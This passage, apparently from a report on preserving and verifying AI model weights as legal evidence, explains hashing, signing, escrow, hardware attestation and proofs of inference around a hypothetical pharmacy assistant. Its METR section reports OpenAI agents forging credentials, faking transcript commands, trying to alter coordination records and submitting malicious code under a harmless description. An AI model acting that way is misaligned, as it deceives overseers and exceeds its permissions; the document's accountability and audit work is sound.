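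The same model can also disappear from different services at different times. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but change nothing in the API for the time being. Microsoft scheduled two versions of GPT-4o for retirement from standard deployments on its own cloud on 31 March, while OpenAI kept one of them, the May 2024 version, in its API until October. An expert who has lost access to a model on one service may therefore still find it on another. But the API model is only a partial substitute for the one in ChatGPT, which had its own system prompt, filters and memory, and may have used another version of GPT-4o.

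Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of released models partly so that it could offer those models again later. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi notes that the promise would lapse if the company closed, and suggests committing in advance to have someone else take over the weights. People suing over a failed company's products would then still have the weights to examine. OpenAI's retirement policy includes no comparable promise about weights.

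Storing the weights also does not let an outsider run them. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, it kept the model available to paying users of its website and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally but does not promise the same access for every future model. To run other retired models, an expert would need the company's cooperation or a court order.

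### What METR was able to examine

In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack. A month earlier, METR had asked that investigators be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also asked for complete transcripts or working environments, and for interviews with staff.

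OpenAI gave METR much of this. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. But they could not query the internal model that did most of the work. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

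Locking the model away was a sensible precaution, and OpenAI may yet let someone test it. For now, investigators can study what the agents did but cannot try the main model in new situations. The agreed scope of METR's investigation did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic had studied a similar question about Claude Mythos 5 by rerunning the model with altered evidence. A company that seals a dangerous model should therefore plan how an investigator can test it safely, for example on an isolated machine with no internet connection.

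The records had gaps too. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, in some cases because the agent's container, the isolated computing environment it worked in, had been reset. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages from the board. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

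About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false command, because the agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators also saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board, but saw none succeed. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, and according to its own chronology, agents forged administrator credentials for Artifactory on 13 July. The agents may therefore have been able to alter the board for up to a week before it was copied. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had changed it materially but could not rule this out. An earlier copy, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have reduced the doubt.

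The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what the investigators understood. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received a broader set of 1,196, covering agents that had used the message board whether or not they joined the attack. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent that had coordinated much of the work. An expert who receives a selection of records should ask how the company chose them and also request a random sample.

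Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. This model had taken part in the attack, and it made mistakes in the analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart. It also did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. In a lawsuit, the other side would probably challenge findings that depend on such a model, so an expert should have people check a random sample of its work against the original records.

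## Proving that the preserved weights are the original ones

On day 200 the pharmacy company hands the experts a drive and says it contains the incident version. Nothing in the 16 gigabytes of numbers shows when somebody last changed them. Anyone can reset a file's date, and the old and patched models look alike until somebody runs them. The company needs an early record of exactly which numbers the file contained, kept where the company cannot alter it.

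### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. The commonly used SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the experts hash the file on the drive and get the value the company recorded on day 2, they can treat the two files as identical. American courts are used to such comparisons. Since 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify that a copy matches its original, and the drafters' note gives hashes as the ordinary method.

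Older hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer safe for this purpose, because researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest company could prepare such a pair, publish the shared hash and decide later which file to hand over.

A published or deposited hash is a commitment, because it fixes the content of a file without revealing it. Nobody can reconstruct eight billion weights from a 32-byte hash, but an outsider who suspects the wording of a short system prompt can hash that wording and compare the results. The company should therefore add a long random number to any short file before hashing it, and keep the number with the file.

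A digital signature can show who computed a hash, which the hash alone does not. The signer signs the hash with a private key, which they keep secret, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, treats each signature as a claim by the signer that others can decide whether to trust. A valid signature does not prove that the claim is true, since a company can also sign a false one.

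To get a trusted timestamp under the protocol in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), a company sends a hash of the model file to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs the result with its own key. The authority never sees the model. The timestamp proves that the file existed by that time, but by design it does not identify who requested it. A company could obtain timestamps for ten versions of a model and later produce only the one for the safest version, and nobody else would know about the other nine.

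A public append-only log makes this harder. Anyone can read such a log and check that nobody has removed or rewritten earlier entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes logs of the certificates that identify websites and notes that the same mechanism could record any kind of data. If the company must log one hash per release under its own name, it would have to explain a second hash for the same release.

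A dishonest log operator could still show different lists to different people, as Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, addresses this by having outside parties check the log's operation, add their own signatures and optionally keep a full copy.

### What a late hash cannot prove

Suppose the pharmacy company first hashes its saved copy on day 11, the day after the claim letter, and has the hash timestamped. On day 200 the experts get the same hash. The match proves that nobody has altered the file since day 11, but it doesn't show when the file was created. Someone could have fine-tuned the saved copy on day 10 so that it gave dangerous doses in 0.5% of conversations instead of 2%, and the two hashes would still match.

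A hash logged at release is much stronger evidence, because to cheat, the company would have had to prepare a safer-looking file before it knew that anyone would be hurt.

If the company made no such commitment, the experts can look for hashes that its software recorded for other reasons. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that companies can package a model as a container image, a bundle that the serving software can fetch by its hash. Deployment records from before the incident may then contain the hash of the whole bundle. If the company loaded the model as loose files from cloud storage, there is often no such record, though a backup system might have kept one. If the experts find no hash, they can check whether the copy's behavior is consistent with the old logs. A match would support the company's account, but a slightly altered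 model could also pass.

Hashing a model takes too little work to justify skipping it. Kliukovkin downloaded 14 gigabytes, nearly the size of the pharmacy model, in 190.3 seconds without hashing and 190.4 seconds when the software hashed the data as it arrived. Hashing it afterwards added 13 seconds. At 140 gigabytes, a separate pass added about 20 minutes because the machine had to read everything from disk again, while hashing during the download still added almost no time.

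### A hash tree for the pharmacy model

A single hash can show that a file has changed, but not where. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, can show both. To build one for the pharmacy model, software first divides the 16 gigabytes into blocks of 4 MiB, or 4,194,304 bytes:

16,000,000,000 ÷ 4,194,304 ≈ 3,814.7, which means 3,815 blocks.

The company hashes each block, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, remains. An odd hash at the end of a row moves up unchanged. The 3,815 block hashes become 1,908, then 954, and so on. The tree has 12 levels above the block hashes because 3,815 is between 2¹¹ (2,048) and 2¹² (4,096). The 32-byte root commits the company to every block.

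To prove that one block belongs to the file, the company supplies the block and the neighbouring hash at each level, which is at most 12 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 384 bytes. The expert hashes the block, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues to the top. If the final value equals the root, the block was part of the committed file. A court could therefore let an expert inspect one layer of the model and confirm that it is unaltered, without receiving the rest.

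Finding a changed block works from the top down. Suppose somebody has altered only block 2,500. The experts build a tree from the file they received and compare it with the original tree:

1. The roots differ, so something has changed.
2. The hashes covering blocks 1 to 2,048 agree, so the change must be in blocks 2,049 to 3,815.
3. The hashes covering blocks 2,049 to 3,072 differ, which narrows the search to those 1,024 blocks.
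4. Each further step halves the range, and after 12 levels only block 2,500 is left.

The experts need the original block hashes for this, because the root alone would only show that the file had changed. The 3,815 hashes take up about 122 kilobytes, and software can rebuild the rest of the tree from them.

The pattern of changed blocks can also be a clue to what somebody did. Fine-tuning all the weights would probably change nearly every block, while model editing may affect only a few matrices. In one common 8-billion-parameter design, some of the largest matrices contain 4,096 × 14,336 numbers and take up 117 megabytes, so an edit to one would change a run of about 28 blocks.

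Public logs use the same structure, with log entries in place of blocks. When a log grows, its operator can prove that the old entries are unchanged by supplying a few hashes from the tree. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log that has grown from three entries to seven needs four hashes. A log with a billion entries would need at most 31, which together take up less than a kilobyte.

### Signing schemes in use

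The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer makes a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash for each. The manifest can include the weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets. One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so signing does not alter the model.

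The signer can use a company certificate, a key it made itself, or Sigstore, a signing service for software. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate that names the developer or the training system and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. It then records the certificate and the signature in a public log, partly to expose any rogue insider who signs models in the company's name.

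Several companies have adopted or tested the standard. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (October 2025) announced signatures for all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype Google built for Kaggle, its platform for sharing models and data, that automatically signed models when users uploaded them.

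Checking these signatures is less common than making them. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that producers had begun signing models, but that enforcement of the check was still manual when a system downloaded a model to run.

Records of how a model was made are less complete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) tested whether software could turn public model pages into a standard list of each model's components and origins. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the weakest part was the documentation that developers write themselves. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) propose recording the whole training pipeline as it runs, using public logs and trusted hardware to protect the records. This could help the experts find which training step introduced the dangerous doses, but *Atlas* is a research prototype that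 its developers tried on two pipelines.

All these schemes mainly protect people who download a model against tampered copies. After an incident, suspicion may fall on the publisher itself, and outsiders cannot download a closed model to check it.

### How a commitment can fail

Converting a model to another format changes its hash even if everyone is honest. Companies often compress models through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At a little over four bits per weight, the pharmacy model would shrink from 16 gigabytes to between four and five. If the company committed to the full-size file but served the compressed one, the experts would have to show that the second came from the first.

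The records that developers usually publish make it difficult to prove that preserved weights are the original ones. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular compressed format. None of the 198 with suitable files fully recorded the compiler, processor type and settings used for the compression. These details matter because the software chooses a scale for each small group of weights, and a rounding difference can change that choice.

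Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they matched one exactly. After they added a compiler setting and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model, they matched seven. The company should therefore sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, so that an expert can repeat it and compare hashes. It must also keep any calibration file, which guides the compression, because Liu and Tsai could not regenerate one exactly from the same text. Committing to the compressed file as well is simpler still.

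The experts should be wary if the company says that two files differ only because of rounding. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among legitimate differences. In the pharmacy model, that would be 16 million weights. Their statistical check did not detect a targeted edit at all.

A signature can also cover too few of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people keep editing templates and configuration. Adapters raise a similar problem, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists them among the challenges for model signing. If an adapter caused the dangerous doses, the pharmacy company could hand over the base model with a valid signature and leave the adapter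 out.

The manifest should therefore cover the whole incident version, and the company should log a new root whenever any part of it changes. A hash tree makes this easy, because after a small edit to a large file the software has to rehash only the changed blocks and the branches above them.

A developer can also commit to one file and serve another. No hash can rule this out, so the experts would need evidence from the machines that ran the model, such as attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software and data a machine has loaded. A developer could also hand over an older release, since, as Kliukovkin points out, every file a company has ever signed will pass a simple signature check. The signed statement should therefore include the version number, and the log should record when the company deployed and withdrew each version.

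A commitment is little use if the company deletes the file, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. The hash could still authenticate a copy found later in a backup or on an engineer's laptop. It would also be evidence that the file once existed, which was in doubt for the missing taser video in *Hoffer v. Tellone*. But the only real remedy is to deposit a copy with an independent custodian before anyone has a reason to delete the original.

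The party under suspicion usually also holds the signing key. NVIDIA, for example, signs its models with its own key just before publishing them. This protects customers against a hacked download site, but a company that had altered its own model could sign the altered version and put any date in the manifest. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible, but this does not help if the company as a whole is dishonest. The remedy is to involve people outside the company: a timestamp authority, independent witnesses to a log, and a custodian who hashes the deposited file and signs the result with a separate key.

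### A minimum scheme for a closed model

A company that never publishes its weights could still make them verifiable in four steps:

1. **Commit at each release.** The release software lists every component of the system with its hash and computes one root for the whole list. A new system prompt or filter counts as a release.
2. **Log the root publicly before the version goes live.** The entry contains the company's name, the version number, the root, a signature and a trusted timestamp. Competitors can learn from it how often the company updates its product, but nothing about the weights.
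3. **Deposit a sealed copy.** An independent custodian receives all the files, checks them against the logged root and signs a receipt.
4. **Reveal the copy only under an order or by agreement.** A court or regulator names the version. The expert recomputes the root and compares it with the log before running any test.

The custodian could be a software escrow firm. Such firms already hold source code for customers in case a supplier goes out of business. The custodian should store the copy offline and keep it past the agreed destruction date if a claim is pending or likely.

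Encryption complicates the third step. If the company encrypts the files before depositing them, the custodian can hash only the encrypted version and cannot tell whether it contains the right model or random numbers. Kliukovkin lists whether to verify the encrypted or decrypted files as an open question for signing in general, because the two checks give different guarantees. For a deposit, the custodian could receive the files on an isolated machine, check the root, encrypt the files and wipe the machine. The custodian could split the decryption key into three shares, held by the company, the custodian and a neutral lawyer, so that any two could open the copy. The company could not block access on its own, and a single dishonest employee of the custodian could not expose the company's secrets.

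If the pharmacy company released a new model every week, a year of deposits would take up 832 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Updates that changed only the prompt would add almost nothing.

For a frontier developer, security is a bigger obstacle than storage. A two-terabyte model may be its most valuable asset, and every outside copy is another target for thieves. The developer could keep an encrypted copy in its own vault and give the custodian only the root of the encrypted file's hash tree and shares of the key. At unannounced times, the custodian would ask for a few randomly chosen blocks, each with the 19 hashes that connect it to the root in a tree this size. A developer that had deleted the file could not supply them. This arrangement is weaker than a deposit because the developer could still destroy the copy, but the custodian would find out at the next check instead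 of years later in court.

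## Proving which weights were actually in use

A matching hash shows that the drive the experts receive on day 200 holds the file the company committed to, but not that this file answered the pharmacist. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions that save a provider money and that customers can hardly notice, such as a smaller model at busy times, a more heavily compressed copy, or a stored answer to a similar question. Differences can also arise by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions tests of companies that hosted Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. On a rough measure of how the model used tools, some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to the reference version.

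Suppose the pharmacy company sent a fifth of its traffic to a compressed copy that gave dangerous doses in 10% of dosing conversations, while the full-size model never did. The overall failure rate would be 2%. If the company had committed only to the full-size file, the hash would match, but experts testing that file would find no failures and might wrongly doubt the logs. Deployment records might reveal the second copy, but the company writes those records itself.

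### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the chip shields from the machine's own operator, partly by encrypting its memory. The chip can also sign reports about what it has loaded there, using a secret key that never leaves it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, explain how such reports can tie an answer to particular weights. For the pharmacy assistant, it would work like this:

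1. When the protected machine starts, the chip hashes its firmware and system software. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
2. The machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report containing the measurements and the public key.
3. The company checks the report, encrypts the weights so that only this machine can read them, and sends them over. The start-up measurements don't cover the weights, which are too large to include in the system software.
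4. The machine decrypts the weights, hashes them and compares the result with a hash in a public log. If they differ, it stops.
5. The pharmacist's software checks the report's signature and measurements, then encrypts the question so that only this machine can read it.
6. The machine returns the answer with a new signed report, which contains hashes of the weights, the question and the answer.

If the model runs on a GPU, the GPU needs similar protection. It signs its own report, and the protected processor checks that report before sending the GPU the weights over an encrypted connection.

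A pharmacist who kept the final report could prove which weights gave the dangerous answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use in court after a self-driving car accident. But the report covers only what the machine hashed, so the machine must hash any adapter and the system prompt as well as the base model. The protected machine can also compress a model and sign a report linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions, so nobody has to recreate the compression later.

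Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on a compressed eight-billion-parameter model, running it on CPUs without a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar unprotected CPUs and $0.12 on an unprotected GPU. The protection therefore roughly doubled the price, and most of the remaining difference came from not using a GPU. They expect a version on protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

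Apple already uses attestation in a consumer product. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple devices encrypt a request only for servers whose measurements match software listed in a public, append-only log. Apple publishes this software for researchers to inspect and cannot quietly run a different version, because users' devices would refuse to connect.

However, the servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose logging, which protects users' privacy. Investigators could use the public log to find out which releases a phone would have accepted, but they would need the user's own records to establish what the model had answered.

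### Physical attacks on protected hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private firm published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a machine read data as it travels between the processor and memory. According to SecurityWeek, the attack works on the latest protected environments from Intel and AMD, and the researchers showed that it also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on those environments. A signed attestation report is therefore much weaker evidence if someone with access to the machine could have forged it.

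Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and added that it plans no mitigations. This is reasonable if the main worry is a remote hacker, but less reassuring after an incident, when the party under suspicion may own the machine. Experts should therefore ask who could physically reach it. A pharmacy company that rents protected servers from a large cloud provider would probably need an accomplice there, but one with servers in its own basement would not.

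Using hardware from more than one manufacturer makes forgery harder. Apple has begun running Private Cloud Compute in Google's data centres on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only record of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's key should not be enough to forge an attestation.

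### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The statement here is

y = F(W, x, s),

where F is the model's computation, W its weights, x the question, s the random seed and y the answer. The company publishes a commitment to W but keeps W secret. Anyone can then check the proof against the commitment without trusting the company or a chip maker.

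Checking takes much less work than repeating the computation. An old test for matrix multiplication gives the basic idea. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the company claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Instead of multiplying A by B, the checker picks a random vector, such as v = (1, 10), and computes:

- Bv = (65, 87), and then A(Bv) = (239, 543)
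- Cv = (239, 543)

The results agree. If the company had changed the 50 to 51, Cv would have been (239, 553) and the test would have failed. When each entry of v can take two billion values, a false product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Proofs of inference combine more elaborate versions of this test with commitments, so the checker never needs to see the weights.

ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also covers training. A company commits to its data and weights, proves that it trained those weights on that data, and then answers an auditor's questions about either, with a proof for each answer. An expert could ask how many of the pharmacy company's training examples recommended the dangerous dose, and get a reliable number without seeing any patient's data. ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and it doesn't protect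 against bad examples planted in the data.

Such proofs no longer look impractically slow for large models, because one proof can cover a whole sequence of tokens. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate, based on the earlier system zkLLM, that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days, plus 23 days to compute the commitments. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token.

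In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a single GPU proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. This took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost about 6.4 cents. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, handles Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems, in which proving took about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token.

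For the pharmacy company, the arithmetic is a bigger obstacle than the price. Sable can prove only exact calculations with whole numbers, whereas models normally run on rounded decimals. The company would have to serve a whole-number version of its assistant from the start, because after the harm it could not use Sable to prove an answer that the ordinary version had given. In Solberg's tests, such a version chose the same next token as the ordinary model at only 86.3% of positions, although it scored nearly as well on standard benchmarks for the two models tested. The whole-number version might give dangerous doses at a different rate, so the company should run its safety tests on it.

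Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. A company that proved each of 100,000 dosing conversations a month would reach that number in six days. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token, while Sable checks every token. Sable also checks the software's random choices, which FlashProve does not.

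A company could log each question, seed and answer, keep the weights, and produce a proof only if somebody disputes an answer. The proof would show that the committed weights give that answer, but not which machine actually produced it. Another model would be very unlikely to produce identical text if the answer is long and the company did not choose the seed, but many models could produce an answer as short as "5 mg".

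Checking only random parts of the computation takes less computation than proving all of it. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals small parts of it for checking, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove inference on a 7-billion-parameter model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model, though only in one run.

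Song's own design samples the ordinary computation, so it needs no whole-number version. At its default setting, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation. That setting is enough to catch a provider that has switched to a cheaper model, because the switch changes nearly all of the computation. Model editing may alter only a few matrices, so the company could run an edited model and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the computation would require 6.6 times as many samples.

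### Recomputing a sample of answers

Someone who has a trusted copy of the weights can check an answer more efficiently by rerunning part of the computation. Rounding makes results differ slightly even when the weights are the same, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest numbers in the model's final layer, which rounding affects least. The provider records the top 128 once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker feeds the finished conversation through the trusted copy and compares the numbers.

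TOPLOC rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. At most 28 exponents differed when honest providers used different chips or software, but at least 67 did when Ong and colleagues secretly changed the system prompt. They found no false alarms or missed changes in their experiments. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, relied on TOPLOC during training. Its operators could check random batches and penalise invalid ones, so contributors had a reason to be honest every time.

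A dishonest provider can defeat TOPLOC by having a cheap model write the answer and then running the promised model over the finished text to produce the numbers TOPLOC checks. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, prevents this by also checking the random choices made in picking tokens. Given the provider's seed, the checker works out which token a trusted copy of the model would have chosen at each position. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Where they differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token fell short of the expected one, and averages this over many tokens.

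With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish a model compressed to four bits per weight from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When one of the three test models ran on a mixture of chips, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

These error rates do not show that either method would detect the day 3 patch. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not fine-tuning, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect than a large change. The experts may have an easier task if they have both the old and the patched weights, because they then only need to find out which version better explains the logged answers.

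Suppose that, with the recorded seed, the right version reproduces 98% of the tokens and the wrong one 95%. In a 300-token answer, the experts should expect six mismatches from the right version and 15 from the wrong one. If they reject any version with more than ten mismatches, they will reject the right version about 4% of the time and accept the wrong one about 11%. With 3,000 tokens and a limit of 100 mismatches, both errors become very rare, assuming the mismatches are independent.

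Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot use their method on closed models, because outsiders lack the weights. A court-appointed expert or the custodian of a sealed copy of the weights could use it. If the company overwrote the old weights, nobody can confirm that those weights produced the answer. But if it kept TOPLOC's 258-byte records, a clear mismatch with the patched model would still show that the pharmacist used a different model.

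### Records of training

Training records can show where a set of weights came from. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a developer save checkpoints throughout training, along with the settings and the order of the data. A checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. If the pharmacy company's patch took 1,000 steps and the company saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the record would take up about 180 gigabytes, plus the internal state of the training software. The first checkpoint would be the model before the patch, so keeping the record would also preserve the old weights.

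Forged records can pass this test. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu and colleagues started from a finished model, invented earlier checkpoints and slightly altered the training examples so that each step appeared to lead to the next. Another kind of forgery matters more for unlearning. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed that different batches of data can change a model in almost the same way. A company that trained on a harmful example could therefore replace the batches containing it in the record and appear never to have used it.

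*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes checks that make forgery harder. They rely on a model usually predicting examples it has just been trained on slightly better than those it will be trained on later. If the company invented the order of the data, its checkpoints should not show this pattern. The checks caught the forgeries known at the time but could miss small changes to the data, possibly including the addition of a few hundred bad dosing examples. The checker needs both the checkpoints and the data.

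A company can rewrite its own records, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having the company's AI chips keep some of them. Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would collect logs from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that matches each hash. Shavit designed the scheme to enforce international limits on very large training runs. It would depend on secure chip firmware and on inspectors knowing where the chips are. It would probably also miss a small patch. If the patch used one chip and inspectors sampled 1% of the company's chips, they would have a 1% chance of choosing that chip.

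Proving every step of training cryptographically still takes an enormous amount of computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a small image classifier, so 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. Their method instead proves how a finished checkpoint performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score.

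Liang and colleagues' prototype took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, though this covered only the main operations. Experts could use such a system to measure how likely the old assistant was to recommend a dangerous dose, and the company would not have to hand over its weights. The proof would not show how the company had trained the model or whether that model had answered the pharmacist.

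### Which method would have settled the pharmacy case

| Method | Extra cost | Whom one must trust | Would it show which weights gave the dangerous answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | About double in an early test on processors without a GPU | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | Yes, if somebody kept a signed report covering the weights, adapter and prompt |
| Full cryptographic proof | 41 to 93 times the original computation | Nobody, apart from the proof software and its cryptography | Yes, if the company served a provable version and had committed to it beforehand |
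| TOPLOC or Token-DiFR | One quick recomputation for each answer checked | Whoever holds the trusted copy and runs the check | Perhaps, if the company kept the old weights and the right records |
| Training records | Storing checkpoints and repeating some training steps | Whoever checks the records, which a company may have forged | No, but they could preserve the old weights |
| Snapshots logged by chips | Unknown, as it needs new firmware and inspections | The chip maker and the inspectors | Only if a chip logged the right weights at the right time |

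None of these methods can bring back a deleted model, though a signed report would prove that the company had once run it.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full cryptographic proofs for audits on demand, sampling for busy services, and protected hardware where those involved are willing to trust it. The cheapest sensible choice for the pharmacy company would be to record the seed and the hash of the running version with every answer, and to deposit a sealed copy of each version. An expert could then check disputed answers with Token-DiFR. Answers from an unlisted copy would probably fail that check if the copy differed enough from the deposited one.

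A few services now offer customers attestation, including Apple's and two announced in 2025, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. They are meant mainly to keep users' data private, not to preserve evidence. Cryptographic proofs are less mature. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the industry's systems as "early-stage infrastructure", and Anthropic demonstrated FlashProve on Meta's Llama rather than on its own Claude models.

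As of November 2026, according to Song, customers who use closed models through an API cannot verify which model or precision the provider ran. A pharmacy company that hosts its own model could rent protected GPU servers and start collecting signed reports now. A company that rents a closed model would have to ask its vendor for deployment records and trust that they are accurate.

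## How training removes a behaviour, and what ordinary tests miss

If the pharmacy company kept the old weights and can show that they are genuine, experts can test those weights and largely ignore the patch. If it overwrote them, the patched model is the closest thing left to the incident version, and how close depends on how the company made the patch. An output filter leaves the weights unchanged, which is why Marino and colleagues do not count filters as unlearning, while retraining from scratch replaces all of them.

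Most methods in between adjust the finished model by minimising a sum of two terms. Chen, Pal and colleagues, in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write it as

forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss is low when the unwanted material is gone, the retain loss is low when the model still does everything else well, and λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Training a model this way can leave detectable traces, but it can also make the model pass tests it previously failed.

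### Training on right and wrong answers

The usual repair is fine-tuning on corrected answers. The company collects questions x that went wrong, has pharmacists write a correct answer ỹ to each, and adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −average of log p(ỹ | x),

where p(ỹ | x) is the probability that the model gives the answer ỹ to the question x. L falls as the correct answers become more likely. Each training step slightly changes all the weights, or only those in an adapter if the company uses one. The cost is trivial. Two thousand conversations of 500 tokens each make a million tokens, and one pass through them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A data-centre chip running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in two minutes.

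The effects of fine-tuning can spread further than intended. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to answer "I don't know" to some questions tended to give similar replies to commonsense questions. An AI pharmacy assistant trained to decline risky dosing questions might start declining safe ones.

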